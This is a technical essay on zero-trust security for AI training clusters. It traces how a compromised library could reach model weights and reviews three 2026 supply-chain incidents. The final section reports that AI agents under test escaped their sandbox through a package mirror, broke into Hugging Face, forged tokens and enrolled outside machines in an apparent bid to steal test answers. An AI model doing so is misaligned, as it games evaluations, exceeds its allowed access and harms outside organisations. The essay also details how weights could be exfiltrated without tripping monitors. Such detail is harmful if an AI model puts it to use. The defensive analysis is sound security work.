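# Zero-trust access control for AI training clusters and model-weight stores

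## What zero trust means and how a training cluster is laid out

Zero trust is a security approach that checks every access to a resource against policy, rather than trusting a user, machine or program just because of where it is on the network. It developed around the office networks of companies whose staff work from home and whose applications often run in other firms' data centres. AI developers have a different asset to protect, the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions on its use.

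Much of the software that handles those weights comes from outside the company. Any piece of it can be a compromised dependency, meaning a library, build tool, dataset or model file that carries an attacker's code or triggers its execution. Such code arrives as part of an authorized job, so how well zero trust protects against it depends on which accesses the system checks and how often.

### From the perimeter to zero trust

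Perimeter defence puts a firewall between the internal network and the internet and treats internal traffic as trusted. This was getting hard to sustain by the early 2000s. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes firewalls that administrators struggled to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety. From 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised an alternative called "de-perimeterisation", which meant no longer relying on one static barrier around a large network.

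The term "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) compared the typical corporate network to an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. He called on companies to secure access to every resource regardless of location, strictly enforce minimal privileges, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

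His main cautionary example was an insider, Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus and had the bureaus' client passwords. He left in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for his accomplices kept downloading credit reports until 2002, and roughly 30,000 identities were stolen. Firewalls didn't block the requests because they carried working passwords. A compromised dependency can likewise make requests with valid credentials.

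Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) give the standard definitions of zero trust in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tell defenders to assume that an attacker is already present and to treat the company's own network as no more trustworthy than any other. The aim is to limit lateral movement, an attacker's progress from the first compromised machine to others.

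NIST has since shown that commercial products can do this, at least in the laboratory. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems built with 24 technology companies. However, the examples mostly concern office use, and only one of the guide's eight groups of use cases covers services calling other services, which is most of what happens in a training cluster.

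### Decision points, enforcement points and the zone behind them

In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. A policy enforcement point, which is a gateway or agent, lets the request through or blocks it accordingly.

Suppose a training job requests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state from which a job can restart. The enforcement point in front of the storage system holds the request and sends its details to the decision point, which compares them with policy. In Rose and colleagues' scheme, the decision point's inputs can include the requester's identity and past behaviour, the requesting machine's software and patch level, the sensitivity of the resource and current threat intelligence. If the decision point approves the request, it issues any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open a connection.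 It can later order the connection closed.

NIST calls the area beyond the gateway the implicit trust zone, where everything admitted is trusted equally. NIST compares it to an airport, where all passengers go through a security checkpoint to reach the boarding gates, then mix with staff and crew without further checks. An enforcement point cannot control what happens after traffic passes it, so NIST advises moving enforcement points as close to the resource as possible to keep the zone small.

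The size of the area a gateway protects depends on where the gateway can physically go. It can stand directly in front of a single resource. Where individual systems cannot communicate with a gateway, NIST allows one gateway at the boundary of a whole group, but acknowledges that this may not protect each member individually. Micro-segmentation, which lies between these two arrangements, divides a network into small zones and enforces a policy on traffic between them.

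These gateways don't check what happens inside a running program. In a training job that has properly obtained the weights, the developer's code and every imported library usually share one process and one identity, so all of that code has the same access. NIST lists stolen credentials and insiders among the threats that remain under zero trust, but a malicious library doesn't need to steal a credential if the job it runs in already holds one.

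### "Per request" is stricter than NIST's third tenet

NIST's definition of zero trust refers to "per-request access decisions", which fits the term's frequent summary as "verify every request", but the seven tenets that follow are less strict. The third grants access to individual resources "on a per-session basis" and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not necessarily just before the session or transaction. It does not allow permission for one resource to carry over to another.

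The sixth tenet narrows the gap a little by calling for continual monitoring, with possible reauthentication when policy requires it, for example after a set time or when a user asks for a new resource. But the policy's author chooses those triggers, and NIST accepts a balance between security, availability, usability and cost.

The difference between session and request hardly matters for an office worker who opens a payroll application for ten minutes, but it matters for training jobs, which can run for days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records one session, in a cluster of 504 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic of training), that had been running for 165 hours when a GPU failed. A system could check such a job once, leave it alone for a week and still claim to follow the third tenet. Per-request verification, in which the system authenticates and authorises each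 access separately, is the stricter reading. It is the one worth testing against a compromised dependency, because the looser reading will fail wherever the stricter one does.

### The parts of a training cluster

An AI development environment contains far more than GPUs. The table shows the path of a job from a researcher's computer to a deployed model.

| Part | What passes through it | Does its work require reading weights? |
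|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Source code and job requests out, results back | No |
| Build system | Source code and libraries in, container images (packaged programs with their libraries) out | No |
| Package mirror | Internal copies of outside libraries, on their way to builds and sometimes to running jobs | No |
| Job scheduler | Job descriptions in, start and stop commands out to the hosts | No; the address of a checkpoint is enough |
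| Data-processing workers | Raw text and images in, cleaned training data out | Usually not |
| GPU hosts | Container images, data and checkpoints in, new checkpoints out | Yes |
| GPU fabric (the high-speed network between GPUs) | Weights, gradients and intermediate results | No; it carries them without interpreting them |
| Weight store (storage for weights and checkpoints, with its access service) | Checkpoints in both directions | No, if the hosts encrypt checkpoints and the keys stay elsewhere |
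| Inference servers | Weights and users' prompts in, answers out | Yes |

Data processing gets a "usually not" because some filters use models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes prompting a Llama 3 checkpoint to grade examples for later training. But such a filter does not need its own copy of the weights, because it can send text to an inference server and get a score back.

The same reasoning reduces the number of people and systems that need to read the weights elsewhere. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, names five environments where a developer has to protect weights: training, research such as fine-tuning, internal deployment, a public interface for customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. But RAND also observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights. For example, a person can send prompts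 to a server that has loaded the model without having access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as needing direct access, and would confine all of them to weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network.

So only a few kinds of program need to read weights, but they are also the ones that load the most outside code. On Lablup's cluster, for example, the machines that hold the weights run a base image from NVIDIA, a development build of the PyTorch training framework dated 30 August 2025, and separate libraries for model definitions and for fast attention (attention is the operation a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another).

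The same cluster has 63 hosts with eight GPUs each. Every host is connected to three physically separate networks: InfiniBand for traffic between GPUs, 200 Gbit/s Ethernet for storage, and ordinary Ethernet for management. The InfiniBand and storage networks support RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. The operators separated the networks to keep the types of traffic from slowing each other down. The separation improves security only a little, because malicious code on a host could use any of the three networks.

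Traffic to storage comes in bursts. When a session starts, the hosts load the checkpoint and training data, about 200 GB per host over about 25 minutes. Reads then fall to almost nothing. During the main phase of training, the job wrote a checkpoint every two hours and 13 minutes. Over the 55 days measured, stored data grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because old checkpoints accumulated. Each checkpoint contains a usable copy of the model at some stage of training, so a thief could steal a working model by taking any one of hundreds of files in the weight store.

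### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them. RAND, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts, defines five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND asks for zero trust from SL1 up, and ties SL1 to SL4 to the four stages of a maturity model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. The model has no fifth stage, and SL5 mostly adds other kinds of measures, such as a completely isolated network for stored weights. RAND judged in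 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. These levels concern weights, which a developer can keep in a few guarded places. A later RAND report extends them to algorithmic insights, which are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

### A running example

A hypothetical training run helps in judging which defences are practical. The model has one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, so its weights occupy 2 TB. It trains for 54 days on 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 hosts, with eight GPUs per host, and each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s link to the fabric.

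The cluster's hardware follows *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports using up to 16,000 GPUs, eight per server, with 400 Gbit/s interconnects, to train a smaller model of 405 billion parameters. The 54-day figure also comes from Meta, but it covers only a snapshot of the training period. Meta counted 466 interruptions in that time, nearly nine a day, and a single GPU failure could force the whole job to restart.

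The example is fairly modest by late-2026 standards. *TrainMover* (2024) described jobs that run for weeks to months on tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests on newer hosts with four GPUs each and 100 GB/s of network bandwidth per GPU, twice the bandwidth assumed here. Its models include one with two trillion parameters.

At 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s), the full 2 TB could cross one GPU's link in 40 seconds, or all eight of a host's links in five seconds. These are ideal rates inside the cluster, and its internet connection normally has far less bandwidth.

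A host like Meta's, with eight 80 GB GPUs, has 640 GB of GPU memory, which is too little to hold the whole model. Training software therefore splits the model across hosts. In the main configuration for Llama 3, each group of 16 hosts held all the layers between them, and 128 groups worked in parallel on different data. Code on one host could read only part of the weights from local GPU memory. To get the rest, it would have to fetch them from other hosts or read a checkpoint.

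A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights. Training normally uses an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, and a job that restarts without them can become unstable. The optimiser also works on a more precise copy of the weights. This copy and the two averages each take four bytes per parameter, for a total of 12. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model at 1,863 GiB, which is almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) gives 14 because it also counts the two-byte working copy of the weights, which the Olmo software leaves out and rebuilds after loading. *LLMTailor* (2026) likewise puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the two-byte model.

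In the example, each checkpoint would therefore be 12 to 14 TB. At the interval Lablup measured, the run would write about 580 checkpoints, or about 7 PB if none were deleted. The extra size does little to prevent theft, because an attacker who can read a checkpoint can discard the optimiser's averages, round the remaining numbers to two bytes each, and copy out only 2 TB.

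## Following a compromised dependency from installation to the weights

To steal the example model, a thief needs a readable copy of the weights and a way to send out 2 TB. A compromised library can get the readable copy without breaking any access control. An imported library runs inside the training job's process and uses the job's identity, so its requests reach the policy decision point as valid requests from an approved job.

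Suppose the library speeds up the loading of training data. Researchers try it on their laptops, the build system installs it into container images, and both the data-processing workers and the training job import it. One release contains an attacker's code, which looks for weights and tries to send them to a server outside the company.

### Why the request looks valid

Zero trust draws heavily on two older principles. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called for "complete mediation", where a system checks every access to every object for authority, and "least privilege", where every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. Per-request verification is essentially complete mediation applied to a network.

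However, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". In a training cluster, the source is normally the job, which identifies itself with a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that the cluster issues to a running program. Every library inside the program uses that same identity. In NIST's definitions, Rose and colleagues likewise treat the requester as a combination of user, application and device, with no separate identity for a library inside the application.

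Checking more often doesn't fix this. If the weight store served the example's 12 TB checkpoint in 64 MB pieces and checked each piece separately, a complete read would take about 190,000 checks. A malicious library in the training job would pass all of them, because each check only tests whether the job may read the checkpoint. Least privilege has the same limit when it is applied to whole jobs. The training job needs to read the weights, so a malicious library inside it can read them too, even if the job has only the privileges it needs.

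Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this kind of access "ambient authority", meaning authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In their example, a Unix program opens a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Storage software on a cluster often works similarly. It attaches the job's credential to each request automatically, so any code in the process that calls it gets the job's access.

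Most libraries need very little of the access they inherit. Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *ZTD_JAVA*, ran nine Java applications with a total of 103 dependencies and recorded which system resources each dependency used. All 103 ran with the application's full permissions. Forty-six contained code that could access the file system, but only four read a file and only one wrote to a file. Fifteen contained code that could run shell commands, but none ran any. These were benchmark workloads, so dependencies might use somewhat more access in everyday use. Amusuo and colleagues propose a separate zero-trust policy for each library, which would require a boundary between libraries that standard Python doesn't have.

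Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that a "borrowed program", such as a fast sorting program from a supplier, is useful only if it can read the data it works on, but might make an illicit copy unless someone has audited it completely. They thought that writing or auditing every program in-house would be far too expensive for most organisations. Their alternative was confinement, which lets the program read the data but not pass it on.

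### The confused deputy is a different problem

Ambient authority also causes a related failure called the confused deputy, which needs a different remedy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory to record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

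The compiler was not malicious. It had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

A job gives a library the job's authority by running it. Unlike a confused deputy, a malicious library misuses that authority on purpose. Hardy calls this case the Trojan horse and describes it as the "companion problem". The distinction matters when choosing a defence. The compiler would not have overwritten the billing file if it had been able to specify the user's authority when it wrote the debugging output. Specifying authority doesn't stop malicious code in a training job, because that code can specify the job's authority.

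Clusters can contain confused deputies as well, and a malicious library can exploit them. For example, a service that converts checkpoints between file formats might have permission to read the weight store and write its output wherever the requester specifies. A malicious library on a machine with no access to weights could request a conversion and specify an output folder that the library can read. The weight store would receive a valid request from the conversion service. To prevent this, the service must also check that the requester has permission to read the checkpoint.

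### What each step requests, and who checks it

Installation starts with a request to the package mirror for a named version of the library. The mirror can check the requester's identity, whether policy allows that version, and whether the file matches its published fingerprint. These checks don't show what the code will do. If an attacker has published a malicious release through the library's normal channel, its fingerprint will match. When the package comes as source code, the installer may then run its setup script with the privileges of whoever started the installation, and this step sends no request to the decision point.

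Most malicious packages seem to act during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports on 219 malicious packages that its detector found between March and June 2024 on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The attack ran during installation in 94.4% of them and at import in 4.2%. Most of these packages relied on names that resembled those of popular libraries, to catch developers who made a mistake. An attacker who is after model weights, however, has good reason to wait for import, because installation usually happens in the build system, which has no access to the weights, while imported code runs inside the program that uses them.

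An attacker can also make a package's code run without an import. LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, had two compromised releases in March 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only after an import. Version 1.82.8 put it in a .pth file, a type of configuration file that Python processes whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough.

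At import, Python finds the module on the local disk and runs it. The operating system checks that the process may read the file, but the decision point receives no request. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes what can run at this moment: the module's top-level statements, its package's start-up code, and any further modules that these import. All of this code can read files, use the network or start other processes before the program calls any of the library's functions. Chen and Li studied bugs in legitimate packages, not malware, but their results show what import makes possible. Of the 20 published vulnerabilities that took effect during import, 14 allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code.

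The malicious code then searches for credentials by reading environment variables, configuration files and any access tokens the cluster has made available to the program. The environment variables are already in the process's memory. The files normally belong to the account the process runs under, so the operating system allows the reads. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the LiteLLM malware harvested credentials and files in this way and sent them to a remote server.

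Reading a checkpoint is the first step that the weight store's own gateway can check. The decision point receives the identities of the job, the host and the requested checkpoint. It may also receive information on whether the approved software on the host is intact, which helps if someone tampered with a file after installation, but a malicious release that the company approved by mistake still counts as intact.

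Finally, the code opens a connection to the attacker's server. If the cluster sends outgoing traffic through a gateway, the gateway can check which job is sending data, where the data is going, and how much is being sent. It usually can't read the contents, because the attacker can encrypt them. If outgoing traffic bypasses such a gateway, nothing checks the connection.

A zero-trust gateway has at most three clear chances to intervene: the package download, the read of the weights and the outbound connection. It has another during the search for credentials only if the code requests them from a separate service, such as a key manager.

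### The same package in four places

In their section on stolen credentials and insiders, Rose and colleagues write that a zero-trust system should keep a compromised account away from resources outside its normal purview. However, an attacker with valid credentials may still be able to open whatever the organisation has granted to that account. For example, an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open an employee database. Rose and colleagues conclude that attackers will concentrate on accounts with access to the resources they want.

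Both halves of this apply to the data-loading library. Suppose policy lets only programs on GPU hosts and inference servers read weights.

On a researcher's laptop, the mirror allows the download and nothing checks the import. The malicious code finds the researcher's login tokens and keys to the source code. The decision point denies its request for a checkpoint because no laptop may read weights, whoever is using it. An outbound connection will probably succeed, since laptops need internet access, and would let the attacker take source code and credentials.

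The larger danger on a laptop is that the malicious code can start anything the researcher has permission to start. If researchers can submit jobs that run any code with access to weights, the malicious code can submit one in the researcher's name. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder for an attacker to log in from elsewhere with a stolen password, but code on the laptop can act while the researcher is logged in.

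In the build system, the malicious code runs when the build installs the library or when an automated test imports it. It may find credentials for uploading container images. The decision point denies a request from the build for weights, because building software doesn't require them. If the build is allowed to contact only the internal mirror, the gateway also blocks the code's outbound connection.

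Neither refusal keeps the library out of the training job. The correct build system, with proper authorisation, uploads an image containing the malicious library to the image store, and the GPU hosts later run that image. Build tools can also carry an attack forward in less obvious ways. Chen and Li describe a flaw in datamodel-code-generator, a tool that writes Python code. An attacker could supply a value that the tool copied into its output as executable code, which ran only when a program imported the generated module.

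A data-processing worker's identity gives it access to the raw and cleaned training data but not to checkpoints, so the decision point refuses its request for one. The outbound connection may succeed if the worker collects web pages, which requires some internet access, but a worker that removes duplicates needs none. The attacker's code could still try to get a checkpoint through a deputy, such as the checkpoint conversion service, or tamper with the cleaned data. Some file formats allow code to run when a program loads the file, so a tampered data file could run the attacker's code in the training process.

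A compromised library that runs in the training process itself arrives inside the container image, so the hosts may never send an installation request. Its code doesn't need to find credentials, because the job already has them. If the code requests a checkpoint, the decision point approves the request.

The malicious library doesn't even need to make that request or read anything from the weight store, because the weights are already in GPU memory and Python code can reach other objects in the same process, including the model. If the example model is split across groups of 16 hosts, as Llama 3 was, each host holds only about 125 GB of the weights. But the same image runs on every host, so 16 copies of the library can each copy the weights on their own host and send them out separately.

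The hardware does check these memory reads. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a processor that compares every memory reference with the range that the running program may use, and modern processors have more elaborate versions of this protection. It separates programs from one another but doesn't protect a program from a library it has loaded. Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss controlling information after a program has received it, which they call "putting strings on information". Computer systems that could do this were rare and incomplete in 1975, and an access check at the weight store doesn't do it.

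The table shows what happens to the requests in each place. It omits import, which sends no request to the decision point in any of those places.

| Where the code runs | Package download | Search for credentials | Read of the weights | Outbound connection | Authorised route that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Allowed | Unchecked for local files; finds the researcher's tokens and keys | **Refused** | Usually allowed | Submitting a job in the researcher's name |
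| Build system | Allowed | Unchecked for local files; may find credentials for uploading images | **Refused** | **Refused** if the build may contact only the internal mirror | Container images that run on GPU hosts |
| Data-processing worker | Allowed, or made earlier by the build system | Unchecked for local files; finds access to training data | **Refused** | **Refused** unless the worker's task needs the destination | Data files that the training process loads, or a confused deputy |
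| Training process | Usually made earlier by the build system | Unnecessary | Allowed, but unnecessary | **Refused** only if an outbound rule blocks it | None needed |

Refusing access outside the training process prevents an attacker who infects a single laptop from immediately stealing the model, although they can still steal source code and credentials. The attacker must first get code into a training job, and each extra step gives the defenders another chance to find it.

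### Would the theft look unusual?

One reply is that a valid request can still be suspicious. Rose and colleagues argue that a decision point that considers context can detect access that departs from normal behaviour and deny a compromised account access to sensitive resources. This could work well in their human resources example. If the employee normally opens a few records at a time, a request for the entire database would stand out.

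A training job, however, routinely reads whole checkpoints. A job interrupted as often as Meta's might reload its checkpoint nearly nine times a day. One more full read would be hard to notice, especially if the malicious code waited for a real restart. And if the library has been in the job from the start, the monitoring system's baseline for normal activity may already include its reads.

More detailed monitoring could catch a careless thief. Suppose the 16 hosts in a group split a checkpoint evenly when loading it. The checkpoint's higher-precision copy of the weights takes up 4 TB, so each host would normally read about 250 GB of it. A host that read all 4 TB would be reading 16 times its usual amount. A large read that didn't closely follow a restart would also be suspicious. To use these signals, the monitor needs the read volume for each host and the scheduler's record of restarts.

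Malicious code can avoid both signals by copying the weights from memory. The job also saves a checkpoint about 580 times during the example run, and the weights pass through the process each time, so a library that has altered the saving function could copy them then. The save would look the same as any other from the weight store's side.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. Rose and colleagues regard these, together with missed attacks, as the biggest risk of automating policy enforcement. In the example, a mistaken refusal that stops the job for an hour wastes 16,000 GPU-hours. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to have the monitor send alerts but block nothing, and an alert may come too late to stop the copy.

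Behavioural signals are more useful in the other three places. Data-processing workers never need checkpoints. If one tries to request a checkpoint, the access policy blocks the request, but the attempt is good evidence that something on the worker is wrong. If the security team investigates quickly, it might identify the malicious release before the build system puts it into the next training image.

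Within the training process, outbound connections are probably the best thing to watch. A training job mostly communicates with other hosts, storage and a few internal services, so a connection to an unfamiliar outside address should be rare. Rose and colleagues warn that defenders may be unable to inspect much of a network's traffic, but note that defenders can still collect details such as its source and destination. An attacker who expects this could try to send the weights through a service the job already uses, such as one that records training metrics. The destination would then look normal, so the monitor would have to rely on the amount and timing of the traffic.

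## What recent supply-chain attacks reached and where they stopped

Three incidents in 2026 involved compromised dependencies. In March, attackers published the malicious LiteLLM releases. In May, malicious packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, ran on two OpenAI employees' computers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry.

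In all three cases the malicious code targeted credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face reported no theft of weights, and the LiteLLM malware didn't search for them. But the July intrusion at Hugging Face exposes a gap in the defence of laptops, build systems and data-processing workers. Policy can deny weights to the identity that malicious code starts with, but this helps only until the code obtains an identity with more access, as the agents at Hugging Face repeatedly did.

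### LiteLLM: an attack that began in a security scanner

The LiteLLM attack started in another project, Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build systems. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers used compromised credentials on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's ready-made build step, so projects that requested those versions got the attackers' code without changing anything.

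That code searched for credentials in the build system's memory and in the places they are usually stored. It had the same access as the project being built, which often includes the right to publish new releases. Within a day or so, the attackers were using stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of more than 40 packages on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. Their program looked up which packages each token could publish, then released a new version of each. LiteLLM's publishing token also leaked through Trivy, and the two malicious releases appeared on PyPI on 24 March.

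The malware had the same access as the program that loaded it. Datadog's list of what it collected includes environment variables, cloud and database credentials, keys for logging in to remote machines, cryptocurrency wallets and build-system secrets. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, then installed a small program that kept checking for more code from the attackers.

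The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. If it found a token with enough rights, it started new privileged containers, which can usually take control of the machines they run on. Datadog doesn't report how often this worked. This kind of spread would matter a great deal in a training cluster, where data-processing workers and GPU hosts may run under the same Kubernetes system. Although a worker's identity can't read checkpoints, if the worker holds a token that can start a privileged container on a GPU host, the malicious code can take the weights from that host, and the weight store receives no request from the worker.

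PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM releases in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. It used this number to estimate the share of installations that fetch the newest version instead of a fixed, or "pinned", one. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would be about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that, and PyPI puts the unpinned share at 40–50% to allow for the range in the weekly figure. This assumes that installations ran at their average rate during the attack. The attack fell on a Tuesday, so if weekdays are busier than weekends, the true share is probably somewhat lower.

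*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports a much smaller count from Daniel Hnyk, who searched PyPI's public download data and found 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes when he believed the releases were available. His total is smaller because it covers a shorter period, but it implies a higher rate, about 1,020 downloads a minute compared with 780 for PyPI's. Neither PyPI nor Willison explains why the periods differ. PyPI's figure is probably better for the whole attack, because PyPI runs the index and breaks its 152 minutes down into stages.

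Neither number is a count of victims, because an automated build system can download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the affected module. Some victims may have installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that did, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed.

The attack on PyPI ended because users reported it. PyPI received 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that first report. On 27 March the same campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine, but the malicious releases were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A quarantine doesn't help a machine that already has the package. Datadog advised victims to replace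 every credential that the affected program could have reached.

Per-request checks would have had limited effect on the LiteLLM attack, because PyPI did check the upload and the token was valid. A short-lived token would have helped. The attackers may have held LiteLLM's token for as long as five days before using it. If it had expired within minutes, they would have had to publish while LiteLLM's own build was running. LiteLLM has since switched to short-lived tokens.

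Access policy could not have stopped the malware from reading local files on victims' machines, but it could have blocked the later connection to the lookalike address and the creation of privileged containers. Kubernetes already checks every request to create a container, so whether the malware could create them depended on the stolen token's permissions, not on how often the token was checked.

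### TanStack: two laptops at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a more contained case. The malicious packages were part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud and ran on two employees' devices in the corporate environment. The malware used the employees' access to copy credentials from some of the company's internal source-code repositories. OpenAI says the attackers got only "limited credential material" and no other code or information. It found no evidence that they had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

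This fits what one would expect of malicious code on a laptop. But the repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, which are more valuable than ordinary passwords. Operating systems use these certificates to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could try to pass off a fake one. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with them but replaced them anyway, and users of its macOS apps had to update by 12 June.

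A repository is usually a single resource with a single set of permissions, so anyone allowed to read the source code can also read a signing key stored next to it. Checking each read separately doesn't fix this, because the employees were entitled to every read. Moving the key into a separate signing service would fix it. The service could sign approved builds without handing over the key, and the decision point could refuse a signing request without blocking access to the code.

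To contain the attack, OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It is less clear how much its access controls had limited the attack before then. The malware was built to collect credentials and may have stopped once it had them, in which case the attack never tested the boundary around production. The findings also come from OpenAI itself, although it hired an outside forensics firm.

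After an earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, OpenAI had sped up its rollout of several protections, including software to check packages' provenance and a minimum age for new packages. The two affected devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. These protections check the package rather than the person requesting it. The age limit may have been more useful than the provenance check, since a provenance record can be valid even when an attacker gets the project's own build process to produce the malicious release.

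Zero trust could have helped here in one way, because a decision point can check the requesting device's settings. If OpenAI's repositories had refused devices without the new package settings, the two laptops could not have opened them until they were updated. This would also have locked out every other employee still waiting for the update, which is presumably why companies introduce such settings in phases.

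### Hugging Face: a dataset that led to administrator rights

Agents running on OpenAI models carried out the July intrusion while OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. The test ran with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July and concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, which they had inferred might be on its servers.

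The first boundary to fail was OpenAI's own, at the package mirror. The agents could reach the mirror because their work required outside libraries, and the mirror could reach the internet to fetch them. A previously unknown flaw in the mirror's software gave the agents a path to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had already used the mirror to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage by compromising it in early July. Most training clusters need some kind of mirror, and it is easy to overlook that a mirror can be a way out for agents as well as a way in for malicious packages.

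The agents then attacked Hugging Face from a machine outside both companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes users' datasets. One exposed files on the processing worker, including its secrets, and the other let the agents run code there. They then took control of the host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers. It also reports that the agents got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

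The intrusion spread mostly through valid identities. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, highlights a shared account that a configuration mistake had given full administrator rights. One stolen credential for that account gave access to several clusters. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. They could use it to issue their own tokens, which passed inspection because the signatures were genuine.

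Tailscale's *Hugging Face adopts zero trust networking to protect critical machine-learning tooling* describes the company as a customer that had chosen Tailscale's private network partly for zero trust. Tailscale (2026) later described how the agents got onto this network. They read a store of 136 keys, including a reusable key for adding automated-testing machines. They copied that key to machines outside the company and enrolled 181 of them over several days, each with the same access as a testing machine.

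The table sets out what the access checks did at each step.

| Step | Result of the access checks | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the malicious dataset | Allowed, because users may submit datasets | Safer processing software |
| Taking over the worker's host | No request for a gateway to check | Stronger isolation between worker and host |
| Using the shared administrator account | Allowed, because policy gave it those rights by mistake | Removing the excess rights |
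| Using self-issued identity tokens | Allowed, because the signatures were valid | Keeping the signing key where workloads can't read it |
| Enrolling outside machines in the private network | Allowed, because the key was valid and reusable | A short-lived workload identity tied to the real testing machines |
| Trying to read other credential and key stores | **Refused**, 84 times | |

Checking more often would not have changed any of the approvals, since a second check would have used the same policy and the same valid credential. Better credentials would have helped at enrolment. Tailscale argues that its customers should replace reusable keys with an identity that the cloud provider issues to a running machine, so that there is no key to copy. Tailscale is recommending its own feature, but the reasoning is sound.

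In Global Nerdy's *Would hardened Tailscale have changed the Hugging Face outcome* (2026), an employee of NetFoundry, which like Tailscale sells zero-trust networking, writes that NetFoundry's own products would not have stopped the escape from OpenAI's test environment, the malicious dataset or the takeover of the host. Those steps happened inside machines and programs that were authorized to run.

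*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports the 84 refusals, which are the clearest evidence in any of the three cases that access checks stopped something. It also reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code, container images or published packages, and no bulk copying from the internal database the agents had opened. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test.

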